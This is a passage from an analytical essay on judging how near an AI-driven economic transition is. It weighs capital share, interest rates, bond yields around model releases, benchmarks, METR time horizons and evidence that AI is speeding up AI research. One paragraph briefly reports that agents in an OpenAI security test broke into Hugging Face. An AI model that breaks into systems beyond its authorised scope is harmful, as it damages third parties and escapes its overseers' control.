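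He concluded that the singularity is not near, but he called the projection of capital's share "a primitive exercise". Nobody understood well why the share had risen, and some of the rise might be due to housing or poor measurement. The data could not even show whether σ, the most important number in the model, was above or below 1.

The tests also extrapolate present trends, so they could miss an abrupt change. In one of Nordhaus's own examples, output per pilot doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, but becomes infinite when it needs none. No one could predict the second step from statistics on the first. He also sees no reason why σ should stay constant, and in the calculation above, raising it from 1.25 to 2 cuts the wait by 38 years. If AI took over the jobs that earn half of all wages, and the owners of capital received that income, capital's share would jump from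 40% to 70%. At the trend since 2000, it would take more than sixty years to reach that level.

The negative results are therefore good evidence against a singularity soon by the route Nordhaus modelled, because capital's share would have to climb for decades first. They are only weak evidence against an abrupt transition.

More recent figures are mixed. A Reuters column on the AI boom reports that workers' share of American output is still declining, so the capital-share test remains positive. But the whole model is driven by falling computing prices, and some of those prices have recently risen. Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh, "Driving Up Long-Term Rates"* reports that memory chip prices rose 17-fold in a year, and that American prices for computer software and accessories were 14% higher in April 2026 than a year earlier. The chip shortage reflects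 strong demand and may pass, but while it lasts each dollar of investment buys less effective capital.

### Why expected growth or extinction should raise interest rates

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation, or what a lender gains in purchasing power. Suppose a saver consumes 100 units this year and expects to consume 100 next year. If she is perfectly patient, she will lend one unit to get one unit back. Now suppose she expects to consume 130 next year because AI will make everyone richer. An extra unit will matter less to her then. If its value is inversely proportional to her consumption, a common assumption, she will lend one unit only if she gets at least 1.3 back. If most people reason this way, they will save less and try to borrow more, pushing the real interest rate up to about 30%.

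Expected extinction has a similar effect. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive next year, repayment has value to her only in the other 90% of cases, so she needs 1.11 units back for each unit she lends.

The two effects combine in an approximate formula, an extension of what economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg + δ.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is expected growth, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. The parameter γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and δ is zero, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

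Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates to share prices as a gauge because expecting either explosive growth or extinction should push rates up. Share prices would fall if investors feared extinction, but they could rise or fall if investors expected explosive growth, since profits would rise but high interest rates would make distant profits worth less today.

### The evidence on rates and growth

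Economists had often found only a weak link between real interest rates and growth. Chow and colleagues thought this was partly because of poor measurement, since earlier researchers had to guess what inflation people expected. They used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, which pay a real rate directly, and found that higher rates were followed by higher growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found similar results using professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries over about 30 years. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, report that the June 2026 version of the paper again finds higher real rates where people expect faster growth and where growth turns out to be faster.

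The four-country comparison has less data than it seems. The American bond series starts in 1999 and the growth data end in 2022, so there are only four 20-year periods to study, and they overlap almost completely. The larger survey is better evidence, but it includes no growth anywhere near 30% a year.

When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, in January 2023, long-term real rates were low. The American ten-year rate was 1.6%, and in 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also treats interest rates and asset prices as evidence of whether investors expect AGI.

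Real rates have since risen. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. He thinks this rules out a confident expectation of 30% growth soon, but says even 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates.

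A rough calculation shows that a modest probability of a transition would have little effect on long-term interest rates. A dollar from a 30-year bond is worth nothing to its owner if everyone is dead, and very little if everyone has become hundreds of times richer. If investors assign a probability p to one of these outcomes happening within the 30 years, the bond loses a fraction of about p of its value. This raises its yearly return by −ln(1 − p)/30.

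| Investors' chance of a transition or extinction within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 30% | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

Halperin estimates that long-term rates have risen by three to four points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy. A change of 0.35 points would be undetectable among movements that large. Low rates are strong evidence that investors do not think a transition very likely, but they don't show whether investors put the chance at 10% or at zero.

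### Replies to the interest-rate argument

Some critics doubt that investors have formed a view on whether a technological transition is coming. Traders gain money and influence by being right about company profits or central banks, and none has a record of predicting such transitions. If hardly anyone has studied the question, low interest rates may only reflect the assumption that the future will resemble the past.

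In February 2026, a viral essay described a future in which AI destroys white-collar jobs and consumer spending, and share prices fell at about the time it spread. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin takes this to show how far ahead investors look, but the evidence is ambiguous. If the essay did cause the fall, the reaction also suggests that investors had not considered such a scenario carefully before, since a well-informed market should not react much to a familiar idea.

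An investor who expects a transition may also be unable to profit from that belief in time. She could bet against long-term bonds, since the price of a 30-year bond that makes a single payment falls by about a quarter if its rate rises by one percentage point. But she gains only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful to her. If they do so only in the last few weeks, she may have held a losing bet for years and have no time to enjoy the profit. She could instead borrow heavily and spend the money now, but banks don't give ordinary people large 30-year loans without collateral.

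Uncertainty can also push interest rates down. Suppose a saver who consumes 100 this year expects to consume either 50 or 170 next year, with equal probability. Her expected consumption is 110, which is growth of 10%. But an extra unit would be worth so much to her in the bad case that, on the earlier assumption about its value, she would lend a unit now to get back only 0.77 next year. Economists call saving against this kind of risk precautionary saving. Someone who thinks AI might make her rich or take her job could reasonably save more.

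*Marginal Revolution's Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If people only get more of what they already have, extra money is worth less to them as they get richer. If growth brings new goods, such as a treatment for ageing, people may want to save for them. Andrews and Farboodi note that Chow and colleagues themselves list models with a growing variety of goods among those in which interest rates could stay flat or fall.

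### Bond yields around releases of AI models

Andrews and Farboodi study how interest rates change when news about AI arrives, which avoids the question of what the level of rates means. The July 2026 version of their paper examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price. Around these releases, yields on long-term American government bonds fell, on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities. They were still lower six weeks later. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts already had access to some models.

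Other news also moves bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether chance could explain the falls. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with as many dates in each calendar year as there were releases. They also sorted the releases by whether the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved towards an earlier or a later date for general AI. The table gives the probability of changes at least as extreme as those observed if release dates were unrelated to yields, corrected for the number of bonds tested.

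| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13% |
| 17 that moved the forecast earlier | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 that moved it later | 98% | 74% |

Yields therefore fell mainly when forecasters took a release as a sign of faster progress. In the shorter window, the more a release moved the forecast earlier, the more yields tended to fall, but in the longer window this relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. A stricter test, which shifts the whole yield series forwards and backwards in time, gives weaker results, with 8% for all releases in the shorter window and 3% for the good-news ones.

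The pattern is fairly robust. Yields still fall on good news when Andrews and Farboodi drop any three releases, control for economic surprises and market volatility, or look at 2023, 2024 and 2025 separately (counting ChatGPT's release in late 2022 with 2023). At long maturities, the falls also remain unusual compared with those around central-bank meetings, inflation reports and technology conferences. An earlier version of their paper, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, also found falling yields.

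Even so, 30 events is a small sample. More than half fall in 2025, and their windows overlap so much that one piece of unrelated news could affect several of them. The effects also can't simply add up. If each release had permanently lowered yields by a tenth of a point, 30 would have lowered them by three points, yet long-term real rates were unusually high by March 2026. Either most of the effect fades or something else raised yields by more than the releases lowered them.

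### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

In the standard model behind the interest-rate argument, a fall in yields means that investors have become less hopeful about growth, less worried about extinction, or less inclined to expect a world of unlimited plenty. To explain the fall in yields at the average release, they would have to lower their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the total would be about 1.5 or 2.9 percentage points, respectively. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these figures may seem surprisingly large and turn to explanations that other economists have proposed.

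AI could lower safe interest rates if its gains go to people who own shares, while the people who set the price of safe bonds fear for their wages and save more. Caleb Maresca models this in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero, and the extra return that investors demand on shares grows from 6% to more than 20%. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite conclusion. In that model, wealthier households will control more of the AI labour once it exists, so people compete to build up wealth beforehand, and interest rates rise well in advance. The two models predict opposite movements in interest rates because they make different assumptions about who gains from AI.

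The economist Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI enriches wealthy households, which save a larger share of their income, and that these savings push interest rates down. In his account, rates can fall even if no one expects lower consumption.

Howard Kung and colleagues argue instead that faster growth would improve the American government's finances and make its bonds safer. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the bond manager PIMCO, also mentions better public finances, along with precautionary saving, as a reason AI might lower rates. Andrews and Farboodi could partly test whether investors saw the bonds as safer. If investors had come to see default as less likely, the price of insurance against it should have fallen, but that price showed no clear pattern around the releases.

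None of these explanations accounts for why yields fall after good news but don't rise after bad. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the "bad" releases were not bad news. The forecast on another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 points around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the good ones. But nearly all of this movement came from 2022 and 2023, since the forecast was already above 95% by late 2023.

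### Low rates as a missing sign

The argument that low interest rates are evidence against a coming transition assumes that investors would foresee the transition and that their expectations would raise rates noticeably. If either assumption is wrong, rates may stay low even before a transition. For example, if news of faster AI progress lowers yields, low rates might be a result of rising expectations of a transition.

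Suppose a forecaster gives a transition a 10% chance and thinks a coming transition would have a 90% chance of visibly raising interest rates beforehand. Low rates then multiply her odds by 0.1, and her estimate falls to 1.1%. But suppose she gives investors only a 40% chance of foreseeing the transition, and their expectations a 50% chance of raising rates rather than lowering them. The chance of rates rising beforehand is then 20%, so low rates multiply her odds by 0.8, and her estimate falls only to 8.2%. These probabilities are invented, but Andrews and Farboodi's results make the second set easier to defend than the first.

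High interest rates would also be hard to interpret. Sebastian Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, cites the federal deficit and uncertain policy as reasons for higher American yields. Borrowing by AI companies also raises them. Asia Business Daily reports that large technology companies have issued more than $300 billion in bonds, and that the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas compares the effect to an increase of more than 10% in the supply of long-term government bonds. This borrowing could push up rates even if lenders expected nothing unusual from AI.

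### What the investment boom implies

Investment shows what the people building AI expect. Andrews and Farboodi report that Wachter and Wachter (2026) use an economic model to argue that spending by the big American technology companies, together with the industry's forecasts, implies high expected growth in national output, though with great uncertainty. The Reuters column cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment will total $7.6 trillion over five years, about $1.5 trillion a year.

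Heavy investment by companies is evidence against the claim that nobody with money at stake expects a large change. But a company can invest heavily without thinking a transition likely. A one in ten chance of getting back twenty times its money, and a nine in ten chance of losing it all, would double its money on average. A company might also invest to win customers from its rivals, even if it expects the economy to grow no faster than before. Railway and internet investors spent heavily too, and many lost their money even though the technology succeeded.

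### Productivity and employment

The productivity figures are noisy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour grew at a yearly rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, but it was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. If yearly productivity growth typically differs from its long-run average by about 1.5 points, a rise in that average from 2% to 3% would take about nine years of data to distinguish from chance. A rise to 10% would probably take only one year. Flat productivity is therefore good evidence that a surge has not begun, but poor evidence that AI has had no effect.

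Employment in particular jobs may change long before national output does, since employers can stop hiring for one kind of work. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used American payroll records and reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. In the same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. The two findings are compatible, since employers can hire fewer beginners without changing the pay or hours of existing staff. Neither finding suggests that AI had begun to replace workers across the economy.

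The series differ in when they should respond.

| Series | Timing relative to a surge in growth | What its absence would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI | Probably leads by years, since someone has to build the computers | Strong evidence against a surge soon, but investment is high |
| Long-term real interest rates | Would lead if investors foresaw the surge, but might move either way | Little |
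| Employment in exposed jobs | Probably leads, but lags the technology itself | Some evidence against wide adoption soon |
| Capital's share of income | Leads by decades in Nordhaus's model, but might not lead an abrupt change | Strong evidence against a slow transition soon, weak against an abrupt one |
| Productivity growth | Coincides with the surge | Evidence that it has not begun |

Productivity and output can still help rule out a transition in the next few years, but how many years depends on how fast growth can accelerate. To go from 3% a year to 30%, the growth rate must double a little more than three times. If each doubling takes five years, a forecaster who sees 3% growth today can rule out 30% growth for about 16 years, but if each takes one year, she can rule it out for only about three.

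## Reading the technical signs: the case of AI since 2025

Output and productivity respond late, so a forecaster who wants earlier evidence has to look at what AI systems can do. The April 2025 forum post that predicted no AGI by 2030 listed several technical signs as missing, and its author listed more that October. Nobody knew then which signs would appear, so comparing the lists with later events is a good test of such claims. It is also a good test of whether people revise their estimates as readily when a sign appears as when it is missing.

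### What became of the missing signs

The post's first example was ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory. In April 2025 the best system scored about 4% on the second version. In February 2026 Google reported 77.1% for its Gemini 3.1 Pro. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released a third version, a set of small interactive games that people can solve completely. The best AI system scored 0.5%. By September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard set-up. It scored 99.9% on another set-up that used OpenAI's own memory-management features, so only the lower figure is comparable with other companies' scores.

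The post also denied that AI was improving exponentially and faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the length of the tasks AI can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or about eight times in two years. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Epoch AI, which combines 37 benchmarks into one index, dates the start of a faster trend to early 2024, when people were saying that training larger models was no longer worthwhile. The sign had therefore existed for a year when the post said it was missing, although Epoch had not yet published its index.

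In October 2025 the author added that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, were failing and would not improve quickly, and that AI had produced no original scientific insight. Agents have since become much better at software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. Claude matched skilled people on well-specified experiments but was far behind them in choosing what to work on. AI also found the counterexample to a 1939 mathematical conjecture, and in September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics.

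| Sign listed as missing in 2025 | What had happened by November 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| High scores on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 | 98% on the first, 77% on the second | Appeared |
| Fast exponential progress | Task length doubled about every three months | Appeared on METR's measure |
| Agents that complete long tasks | Software tasks that take people 16 hours | Appeared in software |
| An original scientific insight | New results in mathematics | Appeared in mathematics |
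| Fully autonomous driving | Waymo was giving over 400,000 driverless rides a week by February 2026 | Appeared in some cities |
| AI replacing workers in many kinds of job | No broad effect in the labour data | Missing |
| No more errors in simple reasoning | No agreed measure | Unscored |

The post overlooked another sign, driverless cars. Waymo was already giving about 250,000 paid rides a week in the month the post was published.

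Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, disputes how much some of this evidence shows. He argues in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that Anthropic has demonstrated only faster coding, entirely under human control, and that AGI will need new ideas. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the software company Hugging Face. Marcus points out in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that a person had launched the test and that ordinary safeguards would have stopped the break-in. He is right that the agents did not spontaneously revolt, but the break-in is still evidence that agents can carry out long and complicated tasks.

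Marcus also lists what has not happened: nobody lives in an age of abundance, people can still switch AI off, and no machine far surpasses humans in every intellectual activity. The list is a good answer to executives who claim that the transition has arrived, but it is hardly evidence about how near the transition is, because the missing developments are part of the transition itself and would be absent until it came.

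### Updating in both directions

The 2025 post set out in advance what results on ARC-AGI-2 would show. A high score would mean some progress towards AGI, and several more years of failure would mean slow progress, but no score, even 100%, would show that a system was an AGI. A sceptic who holds this view can remain sceptical after AI systems solve the puzzles, but should be somewhat less so than before.

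Suppose that in April 2025 she gave AGI by 2030 a 5% chance. Suppose she also thought a score above 75% by the end of 2026 was 90% likely if AGI was coming by 2030 and 50% likely if it wasn't. Continued failure would have cut her estimate to 1.0%, and success should raise it to 8.7%. If she leaves it at 5% after a success, she had no reason to cite the failures in 2025.

The failures of April 2025 were weak evidence in any case. As a reader objected under the post, Chollet's team had released ARC-AGI-2 only weeks earlier and selected puzzles that the systems of the time got wrong. Those systems would therefore have failed whether AGI was five or fifty years away.

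Some of the signs changed after readers challenged them. The author withdrew the comparison with Moore's law because almost anything can grow faster than that for a while if it starts low. The author also compared AI benchmarks to the rating of the Go program AlphaGo, which rose very fast without measuring general intelligence. If that comparison is right, slow progress on a benchmark isn't evidence against AGI either. Another reader accused Chollet of claiming more for the first ARC-AGI when he designed it than after systems had nearly solved it.

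Optimists should treat their failed predictions the same way. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September at the latest. It didn't, and even at Anthropic the share was only a little over 80% in May 2026. Someone who now raises their estimate of the chance of a transition because of how much code AI writes should have lowered it slightly when the prediction failed in autumn 2025.

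### When a test stops measuring

In the discussion of the post, the author listed ARC-AGI-2 scores of 0.0% for seven models, from GPT-2 to o3-mini. A graph of those scores would be flat, even though the models improved enormously over that span.

A test can hide progress if each question requires many correct steps. Suppose a system must get all ten steps of a puzzle right. If it gets each step right half of the time, it solves 0.1% of the puzzles. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Someone who sees only the final scores will think at first that the system isn't improving, and later that it improved suddenly.

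METR's measure has the opposite problem. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve relating each system's success rate to how long the tasks took people. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. That doesn't mean it can do any two-hour job, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that are easy to check.

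| Model | Released or tested | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the recent values by up to 20%. The last entry is a lower limit. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its current tasks are that long.

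An example with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a test has only five tasks, each about 16 hours long, and a system's odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. A system with a 32-hour horizon will solve each task with probability 2/3, and one with a 160-hour horizon with probability 10/11. On average, the first will solve 3.3 tasks and the second 4.5. The fivefold difference in horizon produces a difference of only about one task, which luck could easily reverse.

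A forecaster who plots the table and treats "at least 16" as 16 will see progress slowing in the spring of 2026. That apparent slowdown is a false absence caused by the length of METR's tasks. But it would also be wrong to extend the old trend and count the result as a measurement. Slower and faster progress since then would look much the same on this test, so she should keep her estimate unchanged and look for a different measure.

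### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most important sign of an abrupt transition would be AI accelerating its own development. Several groups looked for this in September 2026 and reported little acceleration.

In a system card, the document a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI. The company was judging its own work, but it had data that outsiders lacked. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Both statements can be true, since a speed-up of 1.5 times is less than a doubling.

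The threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated for self-sustaining acceleration, a 15% gain in research productivity per point on Epoch's index, comes from multiplying three quantities:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows, which they put at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year
- how much research effort rises with each point on the index, which is the unknown
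- how many points each increase in algorithmic efficiency adds, which they put at 6.5 for each unit of its natural logarithm

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1, so the unknown must be above 1/6.5, or 0.15. To estimate it, they start from a survey in which Anthropic's staff thought Claude made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when researchers had found no clear benefit from AI, so a fourfold gain works out to 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and research effort rises by less than staff productivity because research also needs computing.

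Their conclusion depends heavily on figures that nobody knows well, as a few alternatives show.

| Assumption | Threshold | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' own figures | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows sixfold a year, not threefold | 25% | 9% |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |

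The second row would reverse the finding, and it is plausible, because one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has algorithms improving tenfold a year. The third row also has some support. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that total research effort may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

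Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more confident that the loop is weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a factor of only 1.7. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 post on the same blog, summarises his reasons: OpenAI's own data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process; each further advance is harder to find, so it takes exponentially more computing and money; and he saw no sign that progress had accelerated.

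The same post gives the opposing argument, from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that AI research resembles mathematics because people can check the results and AI can practise on thousands of problems. In 2023 the models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by his account one of them has since solved the Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He expects the same sudden improvement in AI research. But mathematicians can check a proof without training a large model, while some ideas about AI need expensive experiments at full scale, so the comparison only partly supports his prediction.

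### Why a self-sustaining loop could be hard to see

Naam's last reason would be strong evidence if a self-sustaining loop were certain to show itself quickly. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that it might not. His model uses a reproduction number, R, which has a threshold of 1 like a reactor's multiplication factor:

R = χa/σ.

Here, a is how much a small improvement in AI would raise research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose an improvement would raise productivity by 6%, half of that gain survives, and research becomes 2.5% harder. R is then (0.5 × 6)/2.5, or 1.2, so each improvement leads to a larger one in the next system.

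Even when R is above 1, the extra progress can grow by at most a factor of R in each development cycle. At an R of 1.2, it needs almost four cycles to double, or about two years if a cycle takes six months. At first, an observer couldn't distinguish this from an ordinary good year. A steep benchmark curve doesn't show that the loop sustains itself either, because a company that buys more computers will progress faster even if R is well below 1.

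The loop may also run through several companies. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published papers or people changing jobs. The combined R is 1.1. If each laboratory measured only the effect of its own work, both could truthfully report being below the threshold while the industry as a whole was above it.

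Burtsev's model is a set of assumptions about how research works, and he doesn't estimate R from data. But it is a good reason to assign a low probability to detecting acceleration in the first year or two of such a loop.

### METR's assessment in November 2026

Two months after Naam wrote, METR, an outside organization, reported an acceleration in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Its staff had worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, examining internal data and interviewing researchers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

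Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

This fits Anthropic's September statement better than it first appears. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. The ends of the confidence interval give 1.4 and 2.4, so METR's figures allow for a doubling due to AI but don't establish one. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, goes further. Mowshowitz quotes her view that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

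The index may overstate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff using the newest internal model said in quick polls that it made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. The most serious limitation is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check and promises a report from the company within weeks.

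The acceleration was also hard to see from outside. Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's was higher because it included models the company had not released. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Todd had concluded earlier in 2026 that even Mythos was roughly on trend. Naam's observation was fair for the data he had, but those data were unlikely to reveal an acceleration even if one was happening.

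Many people were surprised. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. He argues that anyone who now makes a large revision must have made a mistake before. That is too strict, because outcomes to which a careful forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, and she should revise a lot when one does. Her surprises are a bad sign only if they keep coming from the same direction. Mowshowitz revised only slightly because he had expected the result. To be consistent, he would have had to revise a good deal if METR had found no acceleration.

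### AI as a normal technology

One group of sceptics expected rapid technical progress with little economic effect at first. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write *AI Snake Oil*, took this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change the economy greatly, but over decades.

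Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages that people often merge. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into useful products, and then people and institutions change how they work. The last stage is usually the slowest. Factories gained little from electric motors for almost forty years, until their owners rebuilt them around the new source of power. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, and for good reason. Their example is a program for detecting sepsis in hospital patients that turned out to miss two thirds of cases. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

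High benchmark scores therefore don't undermine their view. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with several *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario has AI quickly automating AI research. Both sides agreed that AI would probably soon master most existing benchmarks. They also agreed that an AI better and cheaper than people at everything would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future.

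The table lists what to watch. Narayanan and Kapoor make the prediction about persuasion and forecasting themselves, and the other entries in the last column follow from their argument.

| What to watch | What they expect | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Rapid gains that exaggerate practical usefulness | Very little |
| Decisions without human supervision | People move into directing and checking AI | Hospitals, courts and banks hand over important decisions within a few years |
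| Reorganisation of work | Decades | Most workplaces rebuilt around AI by the early 2030s |
| Persuasion and forecasting | AI does not meaningfully outperform trained people | Repeated, clear wins over trained teams |

Evidence already weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, though it does not refute it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. But the prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and a donor may be glad to have given.

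Adoption matters more to their argument, and there the comparison with earlier technologies may fail. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has spread faster so far by nearly every measure, and he gives an even chance that the same gap for AI will be under ten years. He argues that a capable AI could do much of the installation and training itself. Electric motors, by contrast, could not redesign the factories that used them. He sees regulation as the best reason to expect a longer gap, and technical skill cannot remove it quickly.

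Weak economic effects in 2026 match what Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but such effects would be just as likely if AI were accelerating inside a few laboratories and hadn't yet spread, so they are little evidence for either view. Faster research at Anthropic is slightly better evidence against the view that AI is a normal technology, though Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that it doesn't remove the obstacles to adoption.

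Someone persuaded by them should mostly move her probability to later years, since industrialisation took several generations and still counts as a transition. She might see a very low chance that world output will exceed 130% of its previous peak in any year up to 2035, but a high chance that AI will have thoroughly changed the economy by 2070.

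## Settling on a number when the model is in doubt

How far a missing sign lowers an estimate depends on the prior and the odds multiplier, (1 − D)/(1 − F), and forecasters disagree about both. The table gives the chance of a transition within ten years, given a missing sign, for three priors and three multipliers.

| Prior | Multiplier 0.2 | Multiplier 0.5 | Multiplier 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
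| 10% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 9.1% |
| 30% | 7.9% | 18% | 28% |

If false alarms are rare, a multiplier of 0.2 means the forecaster had about an 80% chance of seeing the sign before a transition, and a multiplier of 0.9 means she had about a 10% chance.

Most of the spread comes from the prior. Raising the prior from 2% to 30% multiplies the odds by 21, while raising the multiplier for a missing sign from 0.2 to 0.9 multiplies them by only 4.5. Lowering an estimate from 30% to 2% would take a multiplier of about 0.05, which requires a detection probability of at least 95%. The most useful signs in the historical record reached perhaps 80%, so a missing sign will rarely settle a disagreement between people who started that far apart. It matters relatively more when their priors are already close. Davidson's preferred range for AGI by 2036 was 1.5% to 9%, a factor of 6.5 in odds, so within it the choice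 of multiplier matters nearly as much as the choice of prior.

The two choices also tend to go together. Someone who thinks transitions are rare and gradual will pick a low prior and a strong sign, and end up near 0.4%, while someone who expects an abrupt transition soon will end up near 28%.

### Weighting rival models

Planners call it deep uncertainty when people can't agree on a model or on the probabilities that go into it. One response is to keep several models and weight each one. Forecasters then have to update the weights when evidence arrives, but they often forget to.

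Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two models. In the fast model, a transition within ten years has a 40% chance, and progress is so rapid that the warning sign should probably be visible already. The chance of seeing it by now is 95% if the transition will happen within ten years and 85% if it won't. In the slow model, the transition has a 2% chance, and the chance of seeing the sign by now is 10% if the transition will happen in that time and 5% if it won't. The table shows 1,000 futures for each model.

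| | Fast model | Slow model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures with a transition, before looking | 400 | 20 | 420 |
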